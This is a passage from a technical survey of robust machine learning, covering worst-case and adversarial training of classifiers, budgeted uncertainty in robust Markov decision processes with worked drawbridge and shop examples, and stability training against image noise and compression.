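Since the worst case has a formula, one can train on it directly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for logistic regression, whose loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, by replacing the ordinary margin with the worst-case one. The result resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the training loss to keep the weights small, but here the norm is inside the loss, where it has little effect once the margin is large. If the margin is 10 and the adversary can reduce it by 1, the loss rises by less than 0.0001, whereas an L1 penalty of the same size would add 1. They saw this difference when they trained neural networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training on attacked images worked well with $\epsilon = 0.25$, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at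 over 5% error on its training data.

### When features disappear

A predictor may lose features it relies on, as when spammers stop using a word or a camera loses a few pixels. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, modelled such failures with an adversary who can delete up to $K$ features of each input by setting them to zero. Deleting feature $j$ reduces the margin by $y\,w_jx_j$, so the adversary deletes the $K$ features that contribute most. The resulting loss of margin is the protection function of a budgeted plan, with the contributions as damages and $K$ as Γ.

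The same duality step therefore works. Globerson and Roweis used the hinge loss, $\max(1 - \text{margin},\, 0)$, which is zero for margins of at least 1 and rises in a straight line below that. For each training input $i$, they replaced the adversary's maximum with a number $t_i$ and the linear constraints

$$t_i \ge Kz_i + \sum_j v_{ij}, \qquad z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i\,w_jx_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij} \ge 0.$$

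Training also penalises $\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$, so the problem is a quadratic programme, which a solver can handle efficiently. The programme needs a variable for every feature of every training input, so the method suited datasets with about a thousand inputs and a thousand features.

The kind of budget affects which classifier is better. The table compares the weights from the first example with a more even set, on the same input.

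| Weights | Margin | After the worst L-infinity change of 0.1 | After the worst single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 3.6 | 1 |
| (1.2, −1.2, 1.2) | 3.6 | 3.24 | 2.4 |

The uneven weights are better against small changes everywhere, and the even weights are better against a deletion.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on pairs of similar digits, with 50 training images of each digit. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images, their classifier lost less accuracy than a standard one. For telling 4s from 7s with 50 pixels missing, the best $K$ was about 25. A budget below 50 was enough because random deletions do less harm than the worst ones. They chose $K$ using held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test images. A developer who doesn't know what will fail can't choose it this way. On one author's email, the method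 beat the standard classifier for up to about 20 deleted words. Beyond that, both did no better than giving every message the more common label.

This adversary can delete different pixels from each image, but a dead camera pixel is missing from every image. Globerson and Roweis also considered deleting the same features from every input. That version is less pessimistic, but they found no efficient way to solve it apart from trying every possible set of $K$ features.

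### One budget for all the training data

If the inputs share a budget in a different way, the robust problem turns into a very familiar one. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of its weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an adversary move the $m$ training points by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$, with a limit $c$ on the sum of the distances. They proved that, for every $w$ and $b$,

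$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2 \le c}\; \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(1 - y_i(w^\top(x_i - \delta_i) + b),\, 0\big) \;=\; c\,\|w\|_2 + \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b),\, 0\big).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary regularised SVM. (The usual version squares the norm, but it gives the same classifiers with an adjusted coefficient.) The theorem requires that the training data are not separable, meaning no linear classifier gets every training point right.

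The proof bounds the worst case from both sides.

1. Moving point $i$ by $\delta_i$ lowers its margin by at most $\|w\|_2\|\delta_i\|_2$, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. All the moves together therefore add at most $c\|w\|_2$.
2. Since the data are not separable, the classifier gets at least one point wrong. That point's loss is already on the sloping part of the hinge. If the adversary spends the whole budget on moving it in the worst direction, the loss rises by exactly $c\|w\|_2$.

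Suppose four points have margins of 3, 1.5, 0.4 and −0.2. Their losses are 0, 0, 0.6 and 1.2, which add up to 1.8. With $\|w\|_2 = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, the adversary can lower one margin by 1. Lowering the first margin from 3 to 2 leaves the total unchanged, but lowering the last from −0.2 to −1.2 raises it to 2.8, which matches the formula. If every point had a margin of 3, the true worst-case loss would be 0, and the formula would give only an upper bound.

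The theorem gives a physical meaning to a penalty that statisticians usually justify as a limit on a model's complexity. The coefficient $c$ is the total movement the classifier must withstand, and the norm reflects which directions matter. With an L-infinity limit on the movements, for example, the penalty becomes the L1 norm, as in the linear worst case. Xu and colleagues also used this view to prove that SVMs with suitable settings approach the lowest possible error as the data grow. Their argument is that, with enough data, nearly every test point is close to a training point of the same class, so one can treat the test set as a slightly moved copy of the training set. This assumes that both sets come from the same distribution.

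The protection is also small for any one input. If $c = 0.5$ and there are 1,000 training points, the adversary can move one point by 0.5 or all of them by 0.0005 each. Giving each point its own budget of 0.5 would allow 1,000 times as much total movement, which Xu and colleagues consider too pessimistic for ordinary noise. But separate budgets are the right model for an attacker who can use the full budget on every image.

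A norm penalty also doesn't ensure robustness in nonlinear models. Many SVMs map the inputs into a new feature space and separate them there, so the theorem concerns movements in that space. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example in which the mapping places any two different inputs equally far apart, however similar they are. The regularised SVM then gives the same answer for every input outside its training set, and its test error stays at 50% however large that set is.

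### Adversarial training

For deep networks, the standard approach is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a robust optimisation problem with a separate budget for each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

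A linear model has a formula for the inner maximum. A deep network has none, because its loss can have many separate peaks within the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues searched for a high peak with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the image.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has gone too far back to the limit, and repeat from step 2.

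They then updated the network's parameters using the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven such steps and a limit of 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and the budget stayed the same, and only the search improved. Each figure under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find more errors. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from 100,000 random starting points per image, which suggests that gradient methods would rarely find anything much worse, but they acknowledged that isolated peaks of higher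 loss could exist. Certifying a radius within which no change can alter the answer requires a different method.

A network can also learn to resist the search method used in training more than other attacks within the same budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes tests of two CIFAR-10 networks trained against a gradient attack on a few pixels. That kind of attack failed on 75% to 84% of the images, while a random search with the same pixel budget and no gradients failed on only 35% to 61%. On these networks, the pixels that the gradients ranked as most harmful tended to be less harmful than others.

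### Current results and their cost

The public leaderboard RobustBench makes results comparable by testing image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack with a budget of 8/255, the limit Mądry and colleagues used. It scored 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries run only to 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong models on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The best model scored 79.7% without an attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

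Bunzel also estimated how much accuracy the robust models lose on unaltered images by comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

| Benchmark and budget | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, attacked | Average loss against a matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
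| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The two CIFAR-10 rows differ partly because the L2 budget is smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5.

Even a perfect training method might not reach 100% robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises research in which robustness on CIFAR-10 rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%. That figure must be an extrapolation, since the best leaderboard score is about 75%. The limit exists partly because some attacked images also fool people, so the original label may no longer be right. A large enough budget makes the task impossible. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who can change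 every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image plain grey.

### Attacks outside the budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for one set of input changes, and the network can lose its resistance just outside that set. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. It kept an accuracy of 89.3% under their strongest attack within that budget, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes went just beyond 0.3.

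A different kind of change can do as much harm. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the attacker may change a few pixels to any colour, so the budget limits the number of pixels changed, not the size of each change. One of the robust ImageNet models in the study correctly classified only 30.5% of images after a gradient attack on 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a broader test by Dai and colleagues of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Accuracy was below random guessing when they counted the worst result across the attacks. That worst case includes the strongest attacks, so the result doesn't mean that the models fail against every mild change.

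Reznik and colleagues used an image generator, rather than small alterations of photographs, to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The models' average of about 50% follows from the design, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models can match any given choice. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

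## How can a planner limit how often its model may be wrong?

A classifier treats each input separately, but a delivery robot makes a series of decisions, and its model of the world can be wrong at any of them. Preparing for an error at every step makes a plan slow or expensive. A planner can instead assume a limited number of errors, much as Γ limits how many coefficients deviate in a linear programme.

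### Every state at its worst

The usual robust MDP has no such budget. Researchers have studied MDPs with imprecisely known probabilities since 1973, but the modern form dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui adapted the standard solution method to such MDPs (Ou and Bi, 2024, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*). Both papers assumed that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that each state has its own set of possible probabilities and the adversary can choose from each set independently of the others, just as the coordinates of a point in a rectangle can vary independently.

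Rectangularity lets the planner deal with one state at a time. Let $V(s)$ be the worst-case expected cost from state $s$ onwards, and let $U_{s,a}$ contain the possible probabilities of the next state after action $a$. Then

$$V(s) = \min_a \; \max_{p \in U_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[c(s,a,s') + V(s')\big].$$

If the trip has a fixed number of steps, the planner starts with the last one, after which there are no more costs, and works backwards. This is the same dynamic programming that solves ordinary MDPs, except that it also takes a maximum at each state. That maximum is easy to compute for the usual kinds of set.

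In this formula, the adversary sees the action before choosing the probabilities. A weaker adversary has to fix the probabilities for all the actions at a state before seeing the action. Ou and Bi note that this version generally gives less cautious plans, and the planner can sometimes gain by choosing an action at random.

Without rectangularity, the planner can no longer find the worst case for each state separately. Suppose the same unknown probability $p$ applies at two states, and a high $p$ hurts at one but helps at the other. Taking the worst $p$ at each state would combine two values that can't both be true. The robot may also learn about $p$ along the way, so its best action can depend on everything that has happened so far.

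Even computing the worst case of a single given policy can then be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof about a network in which only one state gives a reward. The adversary may use any transition probabilities along the links, as long as the probabilities into each state add up to one, like those out of it. It keeps the reward low by making the route back to the rewarding state as long as possible, and the longest possible route passes through every state exactly once. Finding the worst case therefore shows whether the network has a round tour of all its states, a well-known NP-hard problem.

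A rectangular set, like a box, is overly cautious because it includes the improbable case in which every state is at its worst at once. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) adds that the sets with the best statistical properties are often not rectangular.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only rectangular sets permit dynamic programming in full generality. Some other sets permit it under extra assumptions, for instance about the rewards, but they give a policy the same worst case as a rectangular set would. A planner who wants a less cautious answer from dynamic programming therefore has to change something other than the set, such as what the policy keeps track of.

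### At most D deviations

In the model that Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) proposed in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, each state has nominal transition probabilities and rewards, and a set of values to which they can deviate. An adversary can make at most $D$ deviations. With $D = 0$ this is the nominal model, and with a large enough $D$ it is the rectangular model.

The model has two versions, which differ in when the adversary decides. In the non-adaptive version, the adversary chooses at most $D$ states to deviate before the trip, and the planner never sees which. In the adaptive version, it decides during the trip, and the planner sees each deviation after acting. The adaptive budget counts steps instead of states, so the same state can be normal on one visit and deviate on the next. Suppose an action can lead to state $s_1$ or state $s_2$, and $D = 1$. An adaptive adversary can wait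 to see which state the robot reaches and make that one deviate, while a non-adaptive adversary has to choose one in advance.

Mannor and colleagues proved that the non-adaptive version is NP-hard in general, even when each state's parameters can vary only along a line between two points. If only the rewards are uncertain, however, a planner can find the best policy in polynomial time. For a fixed policy, the damage from a deviation is the expected number of visits to the state multiplied by the drop in its reward, and the adversary picks the $D$ largest damages, as it does in a budgeted linear constraint. When transition probabilities deviate, a change at one state also alters how often the robot visits the others, so the total damage is no longer the sum of the separate damages.

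When rewards are uncertain, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose a robot can deliver to either of two shops, each nominally paying 1, and an adversary can cut one of the payments to 0. If the robot always goes to the same shop, the adversary cuts that payment and the robot earns nothing. If the robot tosses a coin to pick the shop, the adversary has to choose which payment to cut without knowing the result, so the expected payment is 1/2. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) give an example with these values in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*.

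But a random policy is often unacceptable. Patients may object to a treatment chosen by lot, and pedestrians need to predict what a self-driving car will do. Wu and colleagues proved that finding the best non-random policy is NP-hard even with two periods and a single deviating reward. For that small case, they have a fast algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. When transitions are uncertain, even a budget of two makes it NP-hard to decide whether any non-random policy has a worst-case reward above zero.

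### Working backwards with a budget

The adaptive version is much easier, because the planner can treat the remaining budget as part of the state. Let $V_t(s,d)$ be the worst-case expected cost from step $t$ onwards, when the robot is in state $s$ and the adversary has $d$ deviations left. For an action $a$, transition probabilities $p$ and costs $c$, define

$$Q_t(s,d,a;\,p,c) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s',d).$$

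With $\hat p$ and $\hat c$ as the nominal values and $U_s$ as the set of possible deviations, the recursion is

$$V_t(s,d) = \min_a \max\Big\{ Q_t(s,d,a;\,\hat p,\hat c),\; \max_{(p,c)\in U_s} Q_t(s,d-1,a;\,p,c) \Big\}.$$

The adversary either leaves the parameters alone and keeps its budget, or spends one unit and chooses the most harmful parameters. When $d = 0$, only the nominal term remains. After the last step, $V$ is zero. (Mannor and colleagues work with rewards, so they have the minimum and maximum the other way round.)

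The recursion solves a game in which the planner chooses an action, the adversary then chooses the parameters, and the next state is drawn at random. Both players know the state and the remaining budget, so they can work out their best moves backwards from the end of the game. Grand-Clément pictures the game as $D+1$ copies of the state space. Each deviation moves the robot to the next copy, and in the last copy the adversary must use the nominal parameters.

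For $T$ steps, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the running time is at most proportional to $T D |S||A|(|S|+M)$, where $M$ is the work needed to find the worst parameters at one state. Solving an ordinary MDP takes time proportional to $T|S|^2|A|$. A small budget therefore multiplies the work by a small factor if the worst parameters are easy to find.

Suppose a robot has to cross two canals. At each canal, it can use a drawbridge or take a detour. Using the drawbridge takes one minute, plus ten if the bridge is up. The nominal probability that a bridge is up is 0.1, so the expected time is two minutes per bridge. Heavy boat traffic raises this probability to 0.5 at the first canal and 0.7 at the second.

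| Canal | Drawbridge, usual traffic | Drawbridge, heavy traffic | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Second | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |

The calculation starts at the second canal. If the adversary has no budget left, the drawbridge is best and takes two minutes. If it has at least one deviation left, the drawbridge could take eight, so the detour is best and takes five. The planner adds these times to those for the first canal.

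| Budget D | Drawbridge first | Detour first | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | drawbridge |
| 1 | the larger of 2 + 5 and 6 + 2, so 8 | 4 + 5 = 9 | drawbridge |
| 2 | the larger of 2 + 5 and 6 + 5, so 11 | 4 + 5 = 9 | detour |

With $D = 1$, the robot takes the first drawbridge and observes the traffic. If the traffic was heavy, the adversary has used its one deviation, so the robot takes the second drawbridge too. If the traffic was normal, the robot makes a detour at the second canal. Its worst-case expected time is eight minutes, whereas a robot that always uses the drawbridges could need ten with one deviation.

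This protection makes the plans slower when traffic is normal at both canals, with average times of 4, 7 and 9 minutes for $D = 0$, 1 and 2.

All these figures are expected times, so a single trip can be much slower. With $D = 1$ and heavy traffic at the first canal, there is a 5% chance that both bridges are up and the trip takes 22 minutes. CVaR can be used to plan for such bad trips, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) shows that it also corresponds to giving the adversary a budget. The adversary can multiply the probability of each step by a factor, but the product of these factors along the path can't exceed the budget.

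### How large should the budget be?

If deviations are independent, a planner can choose $D$ from their probabilities. Suppose step $t$ deviates with probability $\alpha_t$, and let $m = \sum_t \alpha_t$ be the expected number of deviations. Mannor and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual number is at most

$$m + \frac{L}{3}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18m}{L}}\right), \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

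By Bernstein's inequality, the probability of exceeding $m$ by $x$ or more is at most $\exp\!\big(-x^2/(2m + 2x/3)\big)$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $x$ gives the formula.

For 100 steps with a 1% chance of deviation each, $m = 1$. With $\delta = 0.05$, $L$ is about 3.00 and the bound is

$$1 + 0.999\,\big(1 + \sqrt{7.01}\big) \approx 4.64.$$

The number of deviations is a whole number, so it is at most 4 with at least 95% confidence. The bound is slightly loose, since an exact calculation gives a 98% chance of 3 or fewer. As with Γ, the budget is a smaller share of the steps in a larger problem. For 10,000 steps with the same chance of deviation at each, the budget is 125, or 1.25% of the steps instead of 4%.

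If the parameters are slightly wrong at every step, counting deviations makes no sense, because the small errors would use up the budget immediately. Mannor and colleagues also allow fractional deviations, which use up the budget in proportion to their size, as deviations do with Γ. The same bound applies, with the average size of each deviation in place of its probability. The planner can solve this version approximately by rounding the remaining budget to a grid of values.

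They tested the adaptive version with whole deviations in a simulated shop. Each day the shopkeeper can order items at 5 each and sell them at 50, with room for 20 items. On a normal day the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. A deviation is a rush, a day with 20 customers. Keeping $n$ items costs $2n^2$ a day, and turning away $n$ customers costs $7n^2$. Keeping 20 items instead of 10 therefore costs an extra 600 a day, while having only 10 during a rush costs 700 in penalties and 500 in lost sales. A shopkeeper who expects a rush every day will keep too much stock.

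The simulation covered 100 days, with rushes independent and random. Mannor and colleagues tried three rush probabilities and simulated 100,000 runs. They compared the policies for budgets from 0 to 100 with the best policy for a shopkeeper who knows the rush probability. With a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy performed about as well as the best one. The nominal policy (budget 0) and the fully cautious policy (budget 100) both did worse. The test was favourable because the rushes were independent and exactly of the kind in the uncertainty set, and because setting the budget to the expected number requires knowing the rush probability.

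Like the bound for Γ, this one can fail when deviations tend to occur together. Suppose one day in ten is a festival. On a festival day, each of 100 steps has a 10% chance of deviating, and on other days no step deviates. The average chance per step is still 1%, but the probability of more than four deviations is almost 10%, compared with 0.3% if the steps were independent.

### What the planner has to see

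The adaptive policy depends on how many deviations have occurred, so the planner has to be able to recognise them. Mannor and colleagues give two cases in which this is realistic. A deviation may come with an outside signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or its effects may be very unlikely under the nominal model. In the simulated shop, for example, 20 or more customers arrive on only about 0.35% of normal days, so a rush is easy to recognise. Mannor and colleagues suggest giving the adversary one or two extra deviations to allow for occasional false alarms.

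The drawbridges are less clear, because a raised bridge is possible in both normal and heavy traffic and so doesn't show whether the probability was 0.1 or 0.5. The robot would have to see the boats to tell. Wrong information is a separate danger, which a budget on the model's parameters doesn't cover. However, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies attackers who have a budget per episode for changing what an agent observes.

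The guarantee also covers only the deviations in $U_s$. If a bridge breaks and stays up all day, the probability is 1, and the model does not account for it.

A lasting change is worse still, because it can exhaust any small budget. Suppose traffic is heavy on both canals all summer, and the robot uses the plan for $D = 1$. It meets heavy traffic at the first canal, treats the budget as used up, and takes the second drawbridge. Its expected time is $6 + 8 = 14$ minutes, the same as with no allowance for error, while two detours would take nine. A person would probably see heavy traffic at the first canal as a warning about the second, but after $D$ deviations the recursion returns to the nominal model for the rest of the trip.

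### Keeping track of what is still possible

*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) introduces a more general kind of set that lets a planner represent lasting changes. The set applies to trips with a fixed number of steps in which the robot visits each state at most once. As the robot visits states, it sees their actual parameters and can rule out some possibilities for the other states. The set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states whose parameters are still unknown, at most $k$ different sets of possibilities can remain.

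In a rectangular set, what happens at one state doesn't affect what is possible at the others, so $k = 1$. If the model allows at most $D$ deviations, what remains possible depends only on how many deviations are left, from 0 to $D$, so $k = D + 1$.

Grand-Clément explains how to reduce these models to rectangular ones. The planner adds a label to each state to record which set of possibilities remains, and can then ignore the rest of the history. The new model has at most $k$ times as many states and is rectangular, so dynamic programming works as before.

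A planner might allow two kinds of day, one with normal traffic at both canals and one with heavy traffic at both. The second canal has three possible labels (normal, heavy, or not yet known), so $k = 3$. The best plan is to detour at the first canal while watching the boats, then take the drawbridge at the second if traffic is normal or detour again if it is heavy. This plan takes nine minutes in the worst case, the same as the plan for $D = 2$. On a normal day it takes six minutes on average, three fewer than the plan for $D = 2$.

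Grand-Clément also points out three limitations. The planner has to observe the actual transition probabilities, not just the next state. For some sets, $k$ is very large. With 20 kinds of day instead of two, for example, more than a million combinations may still be possible. It is also unclear how to extend the method to trips without a fixed end, in which the robot returns to the same states.

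*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets that limit the total distance between the actual and nominal probabilities across all states, rather than the number of deviations. These sets are not rectangular, so dynamic programming is not guaranteed to handle them. However, the paper argues that a known proof of hardness relies on unrealistically large sets, and that problems with a small total budget may be much easier.

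## What does training with noise do to a network?

Stability training adds random noise to a network's inputs and penalises the network when its output changes, whereas adversarial training prepares a network for changes that an attacker picks. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) proposed stability training in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* because websites compress, resize and crop photographs, and these harmless changes can alter a network's output. In one of their examples, a classifier gave the label "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, although the two frames look the same.

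### The loss and the training steps

Let $x' = x + \xi$ be a noisy copy of the image $x$. Each pixel value gets its own independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is

$$L(x, x') = L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary task loss on the clean image, $D$ is a distance between the two outputs, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The task loss is essential, since a network that gave every image the same output would have no instability at all.

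A classifier outputs a probability $p_k$ for each class, and Zheng and colleagues used

$$D = -\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x').$$

They call this the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, but it is actually the cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy (the uncertainty) of the clean output. If noise changes the probabilities of two classes from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.09 and the cross-entropy is 0.59. If the probabilities don't change, the KL divergence is 0 but the cross-entropy is still 0.50, so training with the cross-entropy also rewards the network for being confident.

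A network for finding similar images outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that should be close for images that look alike. Its training data are triplets: a query image $q$, a similar image $p$ and a less similar image $n$. The task loss is

$$L_0 = \max\big(0,\; g + \|f(q)-f(p)\|_2 - \|f(q)-f(n)\|_2\big),$$

which is zero once $n$ is farther from the query than $p$ is by a margin of at least $g$. The stability penalty is the distance $\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2$ between the embeddings of an image and its noisy copy.

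Training then goes as follows.

1. Train the network on the task loss alone.
2. Draw fresh noise for each clean image and make a noisy copy.
3. Run both through the network. Compute the task loss from the clean output, and the penalty from the two outputs together.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum, and repeat from step 2.

To save computation, Zheng and colleagues updated only the last layers of the network in step 4. They found that this worked as well as training the whole network with the penalty from the start.

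### Why not just train on noisy images?

An alternative to stability training is noise augmentation, which applies the task loss to noisy copies of the training images. The network must then do its original task on noisy images, which can be too hard. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on 14,000 human-labelled image triplets. They scored the network by the number of triplets it ranked correctly minus the number it ranked wrongly, counting only triplets with an image among the 30 results closest to the query. The score was 7,312 when the network was trained without noise. Augmentation reduced it to 6,300 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and to 5,065 at $\sigma = 0.2$.

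Stability training avoided this loss and slightly raised the score, also on altered images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,312 | 7,368 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 7,286 | 7,360 |
| Reduced to thumbnails | 7,160 | 7,172 |
| Random crops | 7,298 | 7,322 |

The gains are about 1% at most, and the paper gives no variation between training runs, so the smallest of them could be chance.

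Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognise near-duplicates, such as a photograph and its compressed copy. They paired 650,000 images with altered copies, and added 900,000 pairs of different images that came from the same web search. The network classed a pair as duplicates if the two embeddings were closer than a threshold. With the threshold set so that 98% of these classifications were correct, stability training increased by 3% the share of compressed copies that the network detected. For thumbnails, the gain was 1% with the threshold set for 99.5% correct. Stability training also improved the detection of cropped copies.

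On ImageNet, stability training helped more when the images were more heavily compressed. The stabilised classifier's top prediction was correct for 77.9% of the original images, compared with 77.8% after ordinary training. The figures were 75.7% and 75.1% at JPEG quality 50, and 67.9% and 61.1% at quality 10.

### What the penalty does when the noise is small

For small noise, one can work out what the penalty asks of the network. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $f$ at $x$, the table of derivatives $J_{ij}$ of output $i$ with respect to input $j$. Then $f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + J\xi$, so the average squared distance between the outputs is

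$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\xi)-f(x)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\,\|J\xi\|_2^2 \;=\; \sum_i\sum_{j,k} J_{ij}J_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[\xi_j\xi_k].$$

The noise values are independent with mean zero, so $\mathbb{E}[\xi_j\xi_k]$ is $\sigma^2$ when $j=k$ and zero otherwise. Only the squares survive:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\xi)-f(x)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \sigma^2\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2 \;=\; \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

$\|J\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of $J$. For a linear score $w^\top x$, the penalty is $\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$, which is $\sigma^2$ times the squared norm that an ordinary support vector machine penalises. For example, the penalty for $3x_1 + 4x_2$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ is $0.01 \times (9 + 16) = 0.25$. In a deep network, the penalty makes the output vary less around each training image.

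The calculation is nearly the same for the KL divergence. Small changes $\delta_k$ in the probabilities give a divergence of about $\tfrac12\sum_k \delta_k^2/p_k$, so the average penalty is about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k \|\nabla p_k\|_2^2/p_k$.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, had found a penalty of this kind inside noise augmentation. Take one output $f$ with target $t$ and the squared error $\tfrac12(f-t)^2$. Expanding to second order and averaging over the noise gives

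$$\tfrac12(f-t)^2 \;+\; \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla f\|_2^2 \;+\; \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}(f-t)\sum_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j^2}.$$

The middle term is the Jacobian penalty again. The last term can be negative, but Bishop showed that it is negligible at the optimum. The best network outputs the average target for each input, up to a difference of order $\sigma^2$, so the error $f-t$ averages to zero up to the same order. The remaining penalty is Tikhonov regularisation, a classical way to favour smooth functions by penalising their derivatives.

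The argument requires plentiful data, small noise and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum. Under those conditions, augmentation has much the same effect as an explicit penalty. If the network can't fit the noisy task, the last term remains, and if the noise is large, the expansion is unreliable. The ranking network at $\sigma = 0.2$, which underfitted badly, was well outside the range the argument covers.

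### Corruptions the network has not met

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with augmentation. They trained a small network on 200 ImageNet classes for 30 passes through the data, then for 10 more with one of the two methods. They used six kinds of distortion in training and tested the resulting networks on distortions of other kinds and strengths.

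When trained and tested on Gaussian noise, networks using augmentation beat those using stability training only near one noise level, and with badly chosen settings they did far worse than the untreated network. When Laermann and colleagues trained on thumbnails and tested on JPEG compression, even the best augmented network did nearly 10% worse than the untreated one, while stability training did no harm. The comparison is hard to make completely fair because stability training processes two images for every label, but doubling the training time for augmentation hardly improved its best result.

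In stability training, Gaussian noise gave the most robustness to every noise-like distortion in the study, including compression and thumbnails. It did not help with rotations or shifted crops, which required rotated or shifted copies in training and a change to the penalty. The penalty was the KL divergence, which treats one image as the reference, although a rotated photograph is as genuine as the upright one. Averaging the divergence in both directions made the networks more robust to rotation, but with poor settings it could lower accuracy on unrotated images.

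Gaussian noise may not be the best noise to train with. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu, 2023) compares it, as data augmentation, with Cauchy noise, which produces far more extreme values. The tests used CIFAR10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with common corruptions such as blur and bad weather.

| Training images | Average accuracy | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Defocus blur |
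|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 60.5% | 49.1% | 33.4% | 66.9% |
| With Gaussian noise | 65.3% | 63.0% | 58.3% | 64.7% |
| With Cauchy noise | 68.9% | 75.6% | 66.6% | 69.4% |

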